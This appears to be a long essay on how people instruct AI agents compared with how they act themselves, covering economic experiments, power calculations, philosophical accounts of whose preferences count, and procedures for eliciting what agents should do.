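Suppose a player feels a pull of 7 toward sharing some tickets and a temptation of 8 to keep them, so in person she keeps them. Instructing an agent makes her think, which raises the pull to 7.6, and makes the tickets less vivid, which lowers the temptation to 7.4, so she tells the agent to share. If an experimenter makes the tickets vivid again, the temptation returns to 8 and she keeps them. If the experimenter stops her from thinking instead, the pull returns to 7 and she also keeps them. From either result alone, a researcher could conclude that one factor explains all of her generosity, when both were needed. So if changing a factor removes the gap between what people program and what they do in person, that factor is necessary to the explanation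 in that setting but may not be the only cause.

### Measuring both choices in the same people

Most of the experiments compare people who use an agent with different people who act themselves, so an average gap of 0.8 tickets could mean that everyone gives slightly more through an agent, or that one person in ten gives 8 more.

The best published comparison of how the same people plan and play does not involve agents. In *The behavioral validity of the strategy method in public good experiments*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Quercia (2012) had people play common-pot games both by stating a plan in advance and by responding directly. People who planned to contribute when others did also tended to do so in direct play, and those who planned to freeload contributed systematically less than everyone else. The inconsistencies came mainly early in the repeated game, while behaviour in later rounds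 and in a game played once was fairly consistent.

This suggests that some of the gap in other experiments could come from inexperience. If people need a few rounds to understand a game, whichever choice they make first will be less reliable. An experiment in which people always acted first and instructed an agent second could not separate the effect of instructing from the effect of practice.

There is less evidence about agents. Köbis and colleagues had 390 people both write instructions and report die rolls themselves, but their main comparison was with other samples. Apparently no one has published a preregistered replication of the ticket experiment. The closest substitute is the preregistered study by Terrucha and Köbis, in which, according to RC Trust, participants both decide for themselves and delegate. In its first results, what people had earned in one situation affected whether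 they delegated again, which is why order matters.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

Suppose each participant divides 20 lottery tickets with a stranger twice, a week apart, once directly and once through an agent. The order is random, and the stranger is different each time. The strangers are real, so nobody is deceived, and they must accept the division, so participants have no refusal to fear. The strangers are also people acting for themselves, because using computer players would confound the comparison. According to *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, a survey of more than 160 experiments found that people behave more selfishly with computer players.

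In each session, the participant names a single number, because a list would put low offers next to high ones. In the agent session, she sets the number at the start, and the agent makes the offer 15 minutes later. In the other session, she waits 15 minutes and then makes the offer herself. The lottery immediately follows the offer in both sessions, so the wait from offer to prize is the same.

Two other features vary independently:

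- **Who can see.** Half the participants know that three other people will read their choices next to their first names. For the rest, not even the researchers can link a choice to a person.
- **Whether they can revise.** Half know from the start that they can change each choice just before the draw. The rest cannot.

After the second session, everyone sees their two final offers side by side, without labels, and picks the one a third stranger should receive. This choice also counts. Leaving off the labels stops people from rejecting an offer just because an agent made it.

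The four explanations predict different patterns if people offer about 6.4 tickets in person and 7.2 through an agent, as in 2018. If reputation is responsible, the gap should be larger in front of readers and close when nobody can see. If instructing brings out considered values, people should write about 7.2 in all four groups, seldom revise it, and mostly pick it at the end. If distance is responsible, they should write 7.2 and then drop back toward 6.4 when the draw is seconds away. If people use the agent to bind themselves, they should write a lower number when promised a chance to revise it, because an instruction they can undo no longer protects them from temptation.

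To test whether agents increase cooperation by preventing retaliation, researchers would need a game of several rounds in which some people play directly but never learn what the others did. If agents help only by preventing retaliation, these people should cooperate as much as those who program agents.

### How many people it needs

The 2018 offer gap had an F statistic of 4.17 with 193 degrees of freedom, which converts to a gap in standard deviations of

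*d* = 2 × √(4.17 / 193) ≈ 0.29

To have 80 percent power, meaning a four-in-five chance of detecting a real gap of this size, an experiment needs

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 180

people in each group. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5 percent significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 percent power.

Showing that some factor removes the gap is harder, because researchers have to compare the size of the gap with and without the factor present. That comparison uses four averages instead of two, and the extra noise doubles the number of people needed in each cell to about 360, or about 1,450 in total for a two-by-two design.

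| What the experiment should detect | People in total |
|---|---|
| The gap, with different people acting and instructing | 360 |
| A factor that removes the gap, with different people | 1,450 |
| The same factor, if the true gap is half as large | 5,800 |
| The gap, with the same people doing both | 90 |
| A factor that removes the gap, with the same people doing both | 360 |

The last two rows assume that a person's two choices are correlated at 0.5. Having the same people make both choices requires far fewer participants because each person is compared with herself, which removes much of the variation between generous and selfish people.

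Recruiting 1,450 people would still be wise, because people may remember their first offer and repeat it to seem consistent, which would hide a gap. In that case the researchers could discard the second offers and compare only the first offers, between different people, with about 360 in each cell. If the second offers are usable, 1,450 people are also enough to detect whether being able to revise matters only when others are watching.

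The final review would give a less precise estimate than the full sample could, because it is informative only for people whose two offers differ and who therefore have a real choice to make. If they are 30 percent of the sample, or about 435 people, the share who keep the instruction would have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points.

The ticket experiment had about 98 people per group. Even if the true gap is as large as the measured one, a repeat of that size would detect it only a little more than half the time. The experiment also split each group between human and agent counterparts, leaving about 49 people in each of the four cells. With cells that small, it had about an 18 percent chance of detecting that the type of counterpart removed the gap. The refusal experiment was large enough for its main result, because detecting an effect of 0.6 standard deviations requires only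 about 40 people per group, and it had 99.

The first car experiment had 48 people per group, and all five car experiments together had 1,225 people, fewer than this one design requires. Terrucha and colleagues had 460 people, but in only 115 groups. They found that delegating made individuals contribute something in more rounds, whichever set of choices they had (p well below .001). That comparison used all 460, but members of the same group influenced one another, so they provide less information than 460 people playing separately would.

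Terrucha and Köbis plan to recruit 3,200 participants, the first sample on the right scale. If they divide them evenly among four games and four kinds of agent, each combination will have 200 people. If the same people both act and instruct an agent, that is enough to detect a gap of 0.29 standard deviations in each combination, and just enough to detect that one kind of agent removes it. The study as RC Trust describes it does not vary who can see the choices or whether people can revise them, so it will do much less to explain the gap than to measure it.

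## Whether the instruction or the act speaks for the person

Suppose Nora has $20 to share with a stranger and programs an agent to give away $10. A week later, she has another $20 to share with a different stranger, but she divides the money herself and gives away $6. If an agent is going to represent her from now on, someone has to decide which of these choices it should follow.

Which choice better reflects what Nora wants is a different question from which is morally better. Most people would probably say the even split is better, but $6 may still be what she wants to give. The questions are easy to confuse here because the instruction is also the kinder choice. In the die-roll experiments, by contrast, people were less honest in their instructions than in person. Suppose a man calmly writes "always report a six" and then finds that he can't lie when he sees the die. Anyone who thinks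 Nora's instruction has more authority because she gave it in advance should think the same of his. If they would rather follow his honest act, they are judging which choice is better rather than which is more his.

### The case for the instruction

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that persons differ from other creatures in having desires about their own desires. A smoker can want a cigarette and also wish she didn't want one. Frankfurt uses the term "second-order volition" for wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. His unwilling addict takes a drug because he craves it but wants the craving not to move him, and can therefore say that it moves him against his will. If Nora keeps $14 while wishing the money didn't tempt her, she resembles the unwilling addict, and the instruction represents her better than her act does.

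Nora's instruction alone does not show that she has any wish about her desires, because it is a choice about money. She may be content to keep $14 and think of the even split as politeness. Frankfurt also describes people he calls wantons, who don't care which of their desires they act on. If Nora is like that about small sums, neither choice has more authority under his theory. A wish about one's desires also does not always show which desires are one's own. A woman brought up to feel ashamed of wanting anything for herself might wish away desires that are as much her own as any others.

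Other philosophers ask what Nora would want if she knew more. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), a blog post, quotes Peter Railton's version from 1986. Railton imagines giving an ordinary person, A, complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances and faultless reasoning about how to get what he wants. He calls the improved person A+ and asks what A+ would want A to want in A's actual situation, which can differ from what A+ wants for himself. For example, a lost hiker's all-knowing self has no use for a map but would want the hiker to carry one. Similarly, a fully informed Nora might not need an agent to keep her from temptation, but might still advise the real Nora to use one.

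Railton offered this as an account of a person's non-moral good, so the adviser could equally tell Nora to keep the $14. Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994) is more relevant to her question, because Smith used a similar adviser to explain what people have reason to do. But he also thought fully rational advisers would all agree about what to do in the same circumstances. If he is right, the adviser can tell Nora what anyone in her place has reason to do, but little about what distinguishes her from other people.

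In John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, which needs no imaginary adviser, a person compares her general principles with her judgements about particular cases and revises whichever she is less sure of until they fit together. Nora would compare "split equally" with "$6 was fine". She might give up either one, or settle on a third rule, such as equal shares with people in need and smaller gifts to everyone else. Rawls also set aside judgements that people make when they are upset or stand to gain. If that counts against Nora's act, it counts equally against her instruction, because it was her money both times.

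In *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, the economist John Harsanyi (1955) distinguished two kinds of preference that might explain Nora's choices. Roughly, a person's "ethical" preferences are what she prefers when she considers everyone impartially, and her "subjective" preferences are what she actually prefers, her own interests included. He modelled impartiality by having her imagine that she has an equal chance of being each person affected.

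Suppose people's satisfaction from money grows with its square root. If Nora is equally likely to be herself or the stranger, an even split gives her a satisfaction of √10 ≈ 3.16, and the unequal one gives her (√14 + √6) / 2 ≈ 3.10 on average. She therefore impartially prefers the even split. With lottery tickets, though, each extra ticket adds the same chance of winning, and she can expect 10 of the 20 tickets under either split, so she should be indifferent. The even splits in the ticket experiments therefore don't obviously reflect impartial preferences in Harsanyi's sense.

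Nora can hold both kinds of preference without contradicting herself. But she can't use Harsanyi's distinction to decide which one to follow with her own $20, and people who hire a representative often want one who favors them.

### The case for the act

Economists traditionally infer what people want from what they choose, an approach called revealed preference. Douglas Bernheim traces how economists came to define welfare by choices instead of by feelings or underlying goals. Nora's instruction and her act were both choices, so by this approach both are evidence of what she wants. The instruction was not just talk, since it cost her $10, more than her act did.

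An act is better evidence of what a person prefers than an instruction when the instruction requires less sacrifice, for example because Nora can cancel it or because the situation will probably never arise. This argument is stronger still against surveys, in which people give up nothing. When the instruction and the act are both binding, revealed preference gives no reason to favor the later choice. It also requires that someone who chooses one option over another not choose the second when the first is still available, and Nora violated this requirement.

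Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, draws a different argument for letting the act speak for the person from an episode in the novel. Huck, a boy from slave-owning Missouri, is helping his friend Jim escape from slavery. Huck has never questioned slavery, and his conscience torments him for robbing Jim's owner, so he sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in. Jim calls after him that Huck is his only friend. When two slave-hunters ask about the man on the raft, Huck tells them the man is white. He believes he has done wrong out of weakness.

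Bennett points out that every reason Huck considers favours turning Jim in, and only his feelings oppose it. So a person's considered judgement can be much worse than what he does without thinking. Bennett's opposite case is Heinrich Himmler, who sincerely held murderous principles and saw his pity as a burden to overcome. Reflection did not improve Himmler's values, although it may have made them more his own.

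Huck's act was morally better than his judgement, but that leaves open whether the act represents him. Bennett attributes the act to sympathy, which he treats as a feeling and not a judgement. Arpaly (2002), in *Moral Worth*, calls the case inverse akrasia, meaning that Huck does the right thing against his own best judgement. On her reading, talking to Jim on the raft has led Huck to perceive him as a person like himself, although Huck has never put this into words. His reluctance to betray Jim is then a response to a good moral reason, even though he doesn't recognise it as one. Arpaly argues that he would deserve no praise if his reluctance were a mere reflex, like the human tendency to favour animals with big eyes.

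If Arpaly is right, an unplanned act can represent a person better than her principles when it responds to something she has noticed but not thought about. Nora's act doesn't look like that, because she kept an extra $4 for herself, whereas Huck acted for someone else. Bennett says that when someone with decent principles feels a conflict over helping Jim, greed or fear is opposing those principles. He thinks principles are worth having partly because they carry people through periods of meanness and self-centredness. His argument therefore supports Nora's instruction.

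Casari and Cason's trust game is a better parallel to Huck. People returned more money after another player had actually trusted them than when they decided in advance how much to return. Perhaps being trusted made them notice an obligation they had missed when planning.

Bennett thinks people should sometimes act against their sympathies. A mother whose sick child screams at the sight of the doctor, for example, should still hand the child over. He recommends testing principles against feelings and revising the principles when the conflict becomes intolerable, as the poet Wilfred Owen did when the First World War turned him from an enthusiastic soldier into a near-pacifist. This is close to Rawls's method, but Bennett gives feelings a larger part.

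In *Praise, blame and the whole self*, Arpaly and Schroeder (1999) propose a test that favours neither planning nor spontaneity: people deserve more praise or blame for an act when its motives are deeply rooted in their personality and don't conflict with other deep motives. Keeping $14 was out of character for Nora if she usually shares things evenly with colleagues and neighbours, but the even split was out of character if she usually takes the larger share. Applying the test therefore requires knowing more about her than these two choices. Some philosophers reject the search for a true self. *Inverse enkrasia and the real self* argues that even those who judge people by the quality of their motives should stop talking about real selves.

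### Doubts about ranking them at all

The fully informed adviser has drawn heavy criticism. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, accepts that people's actual preferences can rest on bad information but argues that replacing them with fully informed ones is unworkable. One difficulty is that a person can appreciate some ways of life only by living them, and living one may keep her from appreciating another.

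Norlin (1995) reviews two related arguments by Connie Rosati. The first is that a person's good has to connect with what she cares about, and she may not care what her adviser wants. For instance, the adviser must be able to empathise with people's friends to understand how blunt remarks hurt them. A woman without empathy may be unmoved by such an adviser's wishes, just as someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-lover wants her to. The second argument is that the adviser is incoherent. To compare a sympathetic life with an insensitive one, the adviser would have to appreciate each as someone living it would, and anyone that changeable would have no stable personality on which to base a preference.

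The second argument matters little here because Nora is deciding about $4, not what kind of life to lead. The first does apply, since an adviser who felt the stranger's disappointment as vividly as the stranger does might tell Nora to give everything away, and she could reasonably answer that those are not her values. Norlin replies that Rosati's objections apply only to advisers who know everything. We could instead ask what Nora would want if she knew as much as she is capable of knowing. This standard is more plausible, but Nora may have met it both times, since choosing between $6 and $10 takes little knowledge.

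Economists have a similar dispute about correcting people's mistakes. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise the common practice of resolving inconsistent choices by working out what people would have chosen had they reasoned correctly. They argue that this treats each person as a rational agent inside a psychological shell that distorts the agent's wishes. Someone who calls the $10 Nora's true preference imagines that she is really fair and gave in to temptation, but we can just as easily imagine that she is really selfish and gave in to good manners. She understood the sums both times, so there is no obvious mistake to correct.

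Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, defends correcting people's preferences without assuming they have an inner agent. He appeals to structural rationality, which requires a person's attitudes to fit together, not procedural rationality, which concerns how she reasons. If Nora's two choices really conflict, that requirement gives her a reason to reconsider. But she could make her choices fit by giving $6 through the agent as easily as by giving $10 in person.

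*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) proposes a rule for judging welfare that never overrules a person's choices. Roughly, one option beats another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. Nora gave $10 one time and $6 the other, and both amounts were available each time, so neither beats the other. She could also have given nothing or everything both times but never did, so $10 and $6 both beat those options.

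On this evidence, an $8 gift also ranks below both $6 and $10, because she passed it up twice. A compromise between her two choices therefore has less support than either one. But the rule would leave all three amounts unranked if she also gave $8 in person when only $8 and $10 were on offer, and told her agent to give $8 when only $6 and $8 were on offer.

Bernheim and Rangel allow refinements to their rule, such as setting aside choices a person made while misunderstanding her options. Without such a reason to set a choice aside, the rule excludes some amounts but gives no basis for choosing between $6 and $10. An economist judging Nora's welfare can reasonably leave that question open, but her agent has to give the stranger some amount.

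### When people reverse a fair decision

Before deciding which of two seemingly conflicting choices speaks for a person, it helps to check whether they do conflict. In *When Fair Isn't Fair*, Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues (2020) studied choices that looked inconsistent and found that most people were probably applying the same rule both times.

The study's 702 participants at the University of California, San Diego, divided lottery tickets between two poor Kenyan families. Each lottery had 20 tickets, and the family holding the winning one received $10. A computer had already allocated ten, and the participant allocated the other ten. If the computer had given eight tickets to family A and two to family B, for example, a participant could give two to A and eight to B so that each family had ten.

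In one version, participants then learned whether the winning ticket was among their own ten and, if it was, had an unexpected chance to reallocate them. In the example, A now has only two tickets that could win, and B has eight. Participants who had seen only the first kind of decision until then revised 68 percent of their allocations, most often to five tickets each. Across all the groups given this unexpected chance, participants in 44 percent of cases switched from an even division of all 20 tickets to an even division of the ten that could still win. They chose an even division of all 20 and kept it in only 17 percent of cases.

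Together the steps favour A, although each looks fair. The winning ticket is equally likely to come from the computer's ten or the participant's. A therefore wins with a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65, although the participant meant to give each family an even chance.

Perhaps participants wanted the families to have equal chances from the start and then failed to stick to that. If so, those who knew they had this tendency should have wanted to prevent it. Or participants may have been following a simple rule, such as "make the chances equal whenever I have to divide them". If so, they should have wanted to stay free to revise.

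Andreoni and colleagues let 72 people experience revisions for four rounds, then offered them the option of giving up the chance to revise in four more. People chose to bind themselves 41 percent of the time, chose to stay free 30 percent of the time, and were indifferent in the rest. Those who wanted to bind themselves were mostly people for whom it would have prevented nothing, so the 41 percent may not mean that many people wanted protection from their later selves.

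| What people did in the first four rounds | Chose to stay free later | Chose to bind themselves later |
|---|---|---|
| Switched from equal chances overall to five tickets each, both times they could | More than 50% | 17% |
| Never revised | 12% | More than 65% |

The researchers suggest that many people chose to bind themselves to avoid entering their choices twice. But most people with a preference were not indifferent. In another group of 79 people, about 80 percent of those who had chosen to bind themselves or to stay free would not switch even to raise the family's prize by 25 cents. People in the first group who deliberately kept the freedom to revise used it 85 percent of the time.

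Before learning anything about the draw, a final group of 46 people told the researchers what to do if the winning ticket was one of theirs. Fifty-seven percent of these instructions gave five tickets to each family, as did 53 percent of the final allocations people made after hearing the news. Instructions and acts therefore matched closely when both concerned the same situation. The first allocation had seemed to conflict with the later act only because it was not an instruction about that situation. An agent that kept to the first allocation anyway would have done something most of its principals wanted to change.

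Unlike Nora, these participants had no money of their own at stake. Andreoni and colleagues ask whether people with money at stake would justify whichever idea of fairness suited them. Still, Nora might also be following a single rule, such as doing whatever is normal in each setting, if she thinks even splits are normal in written instructions and smaller gifts are normal in person.

Based on the experiment, Nora could also rank the choices herself by considering what she would give up for each. If she has seen what she does in person and would give something up to prevent it, she puts her instruction first. If she would give something up to stay free to choose in person, she puts the act first, or at least does not want the instruction to settle the matter. Most of the Brussels participants who had used an agent wanted to play for themselves next time. But the table above is a reason not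 to read too much into such answers, because what people want matters most when they would otherwise have behaved differently.

### How the answer depends on the explanation

If instructing brings out considered values, Nora's instruction has the better claim to speak for her, because she has compared the possible splits and found a rule she would stand by. For Frankfurt, she must also want the rule to motivate her when the money is in front of her. For Rawls, she must still accept the rule after weighing it against her judgement that $6 was fine. Forethought makes both conditions more likely to hold but doesn't guarantee either, as Huck shows when he confidently condemns himself.

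If Nora tells her agent to give a stranger $10 because other people may read her settings, the instruction mainly shows what she wants them to think of her. If nobody sees the agent act, giving $4 more than she would in person can't help her reputation. The amount she gives in person is then a better guide to what she wants for the stranger, unless she was trying to impress someone there too.

Private self-image is harder to judge. *On the limits of idealized values* describes Betty, who feels passionate about a cause but would feel differently if she understood where her passion came from. If Nora would lose interest in even splits on learning that she only wanted to feel like a fair person, the instruction loses much of its authority. But wanting to be fair is also a desire about what should motivate her, the kind of desire Frankfurt thought important. One test is whether the desire lasts.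 Arpaly mentions Madame Bovary, who throws herself into charity after a love affair ends and gives it up when the next lover appears. If Nora has wanted to be fair for twenty years, the wish is hard to dismiss as vanity.

If distance explains the gap, Nora chose $10 because she barely thought about the money. Railton's adviser needs vivid knowledge of everything relevant, including what it is like to go without the money, so Nora's instruction falls short of this standard. Her act may fall short too, if holding the cash made her forget the stranger. If she needs the extra $4 for the bus home, she considered something when she acted that she had missed when she wrote the instruction. If she would have forgotten about the $4 by the evening, temptation probably distorted the act. Neither case shows that she cares more about fairness when she writes instructions.

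If using an agent changes the game, a person's instruction and her own act may not conflict, and then there is no need to choose between them. Suppose Nora divides $20 with the same partner every day and gives half until the partner gives her less, after which she gives $6. An agent that can't see what the partner does will give $10 every day. Both amounts come from the same rule, so an agent that could see the partner's behaviour should follow that rule rather than always give $10 or always give $6.

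The case for following the instruction is clearest when someone uses an agent to bind herself. If Nora expects to keep $14 in person, doesn't want to, and programs the even split to stop herself, she has already decided which choice should count, and nobody else has to identify her true self. But she must have known what she was preventing. Someone who has never divided the money in person may be binding herself against a temptation she wouldn't feel, or against a good reason she hasn't noticed yet.

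## How to ask people what their agents should do

Suppose a company wants to build a bargaining agent for people like those in the refusal experiment by de Melo and colleagues. An agent that copies how people responded to offers of 2 or 3 tickets out of 20 will accept 62 percent of such offers, while one that follows the instructions people wrote will accept 39 percent. Over 100 offers averaging 2.5 tickets, the copying agent would collect 155 tickets and the instructed agent about 98. The researchers assigned people at random to act or to instruct, so the two groups should have had much the same values. The company would get a different agent only because it had used a different method to find out what people want.

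The situation in which the company studies people may matter even more. Across both groups, people accepted 32 percent of the low offers in the ultimatum game and 69 percent in the impunity game, where a refusal costs the proposer nothing. An agent that learned from one game and played the other could be off by 37 percentage points, compared with the 23-point gap between acting and instructing.

Computer scientists once hoped that it wouldn't matter how they elicited people's decisions. They asked ordinary users to write programs that could stand in for them in simulations, so that a company could test, for example, a pricing scheme for an online marketplace without recruiting buyers. De Melo and colleagues report that the programs behaved like the people who wrote them in some studies, including simulations of economic exchange and parking, but not in others. A designer therefore has to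 measure how much people's programs differ from their own behavior in the specific task.

### Rules, examples, goals and behaviour

Written rules record what a person is willing to commit to in each case, and anyone can check them later. They work badly in cases their author did not foresee, and people can interpret the same rule differently. The AI company OpenAI found such differences in interpretation when it studied public views on its Model Spec, which publicly describes how it wants its models to behave. A language model ranked possible responses by applying the Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80 percent of the time. But OpenAI notes that a rule such as fulfilling requests "from any point on the opinion spectrum" has several reasonable readings, which can produce different rankings. The ranking model had also learned from data on human preferences, which probably influenced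 its reading. So when a language model applies a principal's rule, some of the resulting behaviour comes from the model's training. Rules are the best choice when the cases are few and known in advance, or when someone may later need to check who decided what.

People can use training examples to convey judgements they would struggle to put into words, but several rules usually fit the same examples. If a woman accepts 8 tickets from a colleague and refuses 5 from a stranger, her agent could learn either to accept large offers or to accept offers from colleagues. Asking her about 5 tickets from a colleague would distinguish between these rules. The designer's choice of examples can also influence people's answers, as it may have done for the sellers who saw a stubborn buyer's offers beside a generous buyer's. Examples suit tasks in which people recognise a good decision when they see one,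 provided that the designer picks new cases to tell the remaining rules apart.

A broad goal describes what the principal wants to achieve, so it still applies when something unexpected happens. But it leaves out both the limits she takes for granted and those she would be glad to see the agent ignore. In the die-roll experiments, for example, a dial set halfway toward profit didn't show whether the person wanted the agent to lie or just wanted good results. Goals are useful for agents that have to improvise, but the principal should state separately what the agent must not do to reach them.

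Observed behaviour shows what people do when they have to give something up, and it can reveal conditions they would never think to write down. But it also reflects their habits, their lapses and the limits of the options they had. People can also change their behaviour when they know an AI will learn from it. In experiments by Treiman and colleagues, people refused more unfair offers when they knew their answers would train an AI. Observing people secretly would avoid that effect but would deny them any say in what the agent learns. Behaviour is most useful for small, frequent choices, such as which emails to archive, where a person soon notices a mistake and can correct it.

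### Three ways to interpret the gap

A system that infers preferences from behaviour needs an assumption about why people don't always choose what they want. A common one is that they usually pick the option they prefer but sometimes slip at random. If a share *q* of people would rather accept a low offer, and everyone slips with probability *s*, the share who accept is

*q*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *q*)*s*

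With *q* = 0.7 and *s* = 0.2, this gives 62 percent, the rate among people who acted directly. Raising *s* to 0.4 gives 54 percent. More slips bring the rate closer to 50 percent, but never below it as long as people slip less than half the time. So if most people prefer to accept, random slips can't explain why only 39 percent accepted through an agent. Chance in who took part is also an unlikely explanation, because the two measured rates are each about three standard errors from 50 percent, on opposite sides.

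The system could instead treat one of the two acceptance rates as an error. Perhaps people really want to accept 39 percent of low offers, and temptation adds 23 points when they act. Or perhaps they want to accept 62 percent, and the formality of writing instructions takes 23 points away. The system could also conclude that people have two sets of values, one for acting and one for making rules.

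| How the system interprets the gap | How often its agent accepts low offers |
|---|---|
| Acting is biased by temptation | 39% |
| Instructing is biased by formality | 62% |
| Both are noisy measures of one preference | About 50% |
| People have two sets of values | 39% or 62%, depending on which set the agent should serve |

All these interpretations except noise fit the data perfectly, because each predicts 62 percent for acting and 39 percent for instructing. Watching more people do the same two things would not help us choose between them. An engineer who calls one choice a bias is therefore assuming that the other reflects what the person wants. Treating the gap as noise is no more neutral, because it produces an agent that matches neither what people did nor what they asked for.

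### Procedures for getting a better answer

The missing evidence has to come from the people themselves, and the simplest way to get it is to show them how their instructions differ from their own decisions. A company could ask Nora for an instruction, record a few of her decisions, and then tell her that she instructed her agent to give $10 but gave $6 herself. She might choose one of the two amounts, or she might explain the difference. If she said, for example, that she splits evenly with colleagues and gives less to strangers, the company would have one rule in place of two conflicting amounts.

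Apparently nobody has tested this with agents. In the Kenyan lottery experiment, many people who had seen themselves reverse an even split chose to stay free to do it again, so people who notice an inconsistency don't always want to remove it. A bigger risk is that someone who has just learned that she is less generous than her instructions may pick the larger amount to save face. The company can reduce this pressure by not labelling the two amounts and keeping her answer private.

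People also need a chance to revise their instructions after seeing them at work. Armantier's responders seldom asked to change their thresholds, so a right to revise should leave most instructions intact. But people may react too strongly to the latest result. Suppose an agent refuses any offer below 7 tickets and meets ten proposers, nine of whom offer 8 and one of whom offers 6. If the principal reviews the rule just after the refusal, she sees that it lost her all 6 tickets on offer. If she reviews all ten encounters together, she sees that she earned 72 of a possible 78 tickets, and she may accept that loss for the sake of her principle.

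The timing of a revision matters for the same reason. If a change took effect the next day, people could still correct a rule that works badly but couldn't drop it in a moment of temptation. Principals who could reprogram their cars at any time still cooperated more than drivers, so the delay may be unnecessary in mild cases. Even with a delay, a principal should always be able to stop the agent at once.

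The die-roll experiments are the best evidence for making people state harmful choices explicitly. People asked agents to cheat much less often when they wrote exact rules or plain-language instructions than when they set a dial. An agent with a broad goal could do the same by stopping when it can't get further honestly and asking its principal whether she wants it to report a false number. If she didn't answer, it would report the true one.

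This requirement would not stop everyone, since a quarter of the people who wrote exact rules still asked for lies. It could do harm if designers used it for every selfish choice. Keeping $14 of one's own $20 is legitimate, and someone who has to tick a box marked "I want to give less than half" may give more just to avoid ticking it. The requirement makes more sense for deception and harm to others than for ordinary self-interest. People are also less likely to get used to clicking through it without reading if they see it rarely.

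A company should also ask people separately what their own agent should do and what everyone's agents should do. A manufacturer that asked only one of these questions about the self-sacrificing cars in Bonnefon and colleagues' surveys would misjudge people's answers to the other.

Someone who cares only about money can give one answer for her own agent and another for everyone's. In the common-pot game with four neighbours, a selfish player does best by telling her own agent to contribute nothing. If she is choosing one rule for all four agents, she picks full contribution because it doubles her coins. That rule sounds generous, but her motive is still selfish. A more revealing question would be whether her agent should contribute if the other three have promised to, because she could then gain by contributing nothing.

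### Choosing without knowing one's position

People choosing a rule for everyone can also bias it toward their own circumstances. A person who knows she is rich may sincerely favour rules that suit the rich. John Rawls proposed that people should choose principles from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own position in the society those principles will govern.

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) used this idea in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* to have people choose principles for an AI. In five studies with 2,508 participants, people behind the veil more often chose principles that prioritized the worst-off than people who knew their position did. They were also more likely to endorse such principles on reflection. The researchers attribute the difference to greater consideration of fairness, not to political views or attitudes to risk.

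Attitudes to risk need to be ruled out because someone cautious could make the same choice. Suppose one principle gives three people 12 units each and a fourth person 1, while another gives three people 10 each and the fourth 4. Someone equally likely to be any of the four would get 9.25 units on average under the first principle and 8.5 under the second. She might choose the second because she thinks the worst-off person matters most, or because she is afraid of ending up with 1 unit. The finding suggests that fear was not the main reason.

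Another strength is the check on whether people stand by their choices after reflection, which most of the experiments on agents didn't include. But the veil is a way to choose principles for a system that serves many people. Nora's own agent has to represent her in particular, and she would have little reason to use it if it were impartial between her and the person it bargains with. The veil is better suited to choosing the default settings that a manufacturer gives everyone, which the Chinese car experiment suggests matter a good deal.

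### Whether fair instructions survive competition

People may abandon the fair instructions a company elicits if fair agents do badly against selfish ones. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, an economic model from November 2026, describes how that could happen. People meet in random pairs and play a prisoner's dilemma once. Some are selfish, and others are conditional cooperators, who get extra satisfaction when both sides cooperate. Nobody can see the other person's type. Each person chooses either a "moral" AI, which can only cooperate, or an unconstrained one, which can cooperate or defect. Both AIs are free, and each side sees the other's choice of AI before acting. Over time, the type of person who earns more becomes more common.

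In the paper's example, both players earn 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. Conditional cooperators value mutual cooperation at 6 instead of 3. Without AI, they cooperate only if they expect at least half of the people they meet to cooperate. If conditional cooperators make up 30 percent of the population, everyone defects and earns 1.

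A moral AI changes this because other people can see that its user has to cooperate. When 30 percent of the population are conditional cooperators, the model's formulas imply that about 53 percent of those cooperators adopt the AI, or about 16 percent of the whole population.

| Type of person | Average earnings with moral AI available |
|---|---|
| Conditional cooperator with a moral AI | 0.90 |
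| Conditional cooperator with an unconstrained AI | 1.32 |
| Selfish person | 1.64 |

Users of the moral AI earn less than the payoff of 1 they would get if nobody had AI, but the satisfaction of cooperating makes up for it. Selfish people gain most because they can exploit anyone whose AI has to cooperate, so they become more common until conditional cooperators have fallen from 30 percent to about 17 percent of the population. By then nobody uses the moral AI, everyone defects again, and fewer people want to cooperate than before the AI existed.

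The decline stops earlier if people can't always see which AI they face. If they see it half the time, conditional cooperators stop adopting the moral AI once their share falls to a third, so at 30 percent none would adopt it. If the moral AI's safeguards occasionally fail, its users can sometimes defect, so they keep using it slightly longer and selection against cooperators continues further.

The outlook is better if people can refuse to deal with each other. Everyone, including selfish people, may then choose the moral AI and turn away anyone who doesn't use it. In that case everyone earns 3, and selfish people have no advantage. But the model also has outcomes in which selfish people do better even though people can refuse.

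The result depends heavily on an AI that cooperates with everyone, but few principals in the experiment by Terrucha and colleagues wrote unconditional instructions. The paper on moral AI cites work by Tennenholtz showing that programs able to read each other's code can sustain cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma, because each can cooperate only with programs that will do the same. Values may also not spread according to how much they earn the people who hold them. The model is therefore a better warning about unconditional generosity than about fair instructions in general. When a company asks a principal how much her agent should give, it should also ask whom the agent should deal with and what it should do if the other side takes advantage.

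### When people hand over the decision

All these procedures assume that people want an agent to decide for them, but most participants in the bargaining experiment in *Choose Your Agent* did not. When asked which kind of help they would want in another game, 44 percent chose the version in which the language model recommended a move and they made the decision. Only 19 percent chose the version that acted for them, 15 percent wanted comments on their own ideas, and 21 percent wanted no AI.

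People were more willing to delegate an occasional turn. When the model could act for them, about 65 percent let it make at least one proposal. Those who preferred this version said it made decisions easier, while those who wanted no AI mentioned trust and control. The researchers had not told participants that the model bargained better than people, so they had little reason to give up control for higher earnings. The time limit also mattered, because people had 60 seconds for each proposal and the model took more than 10 seconds to respond. This left less time to consider its advice but made no difference to someone who let it act.

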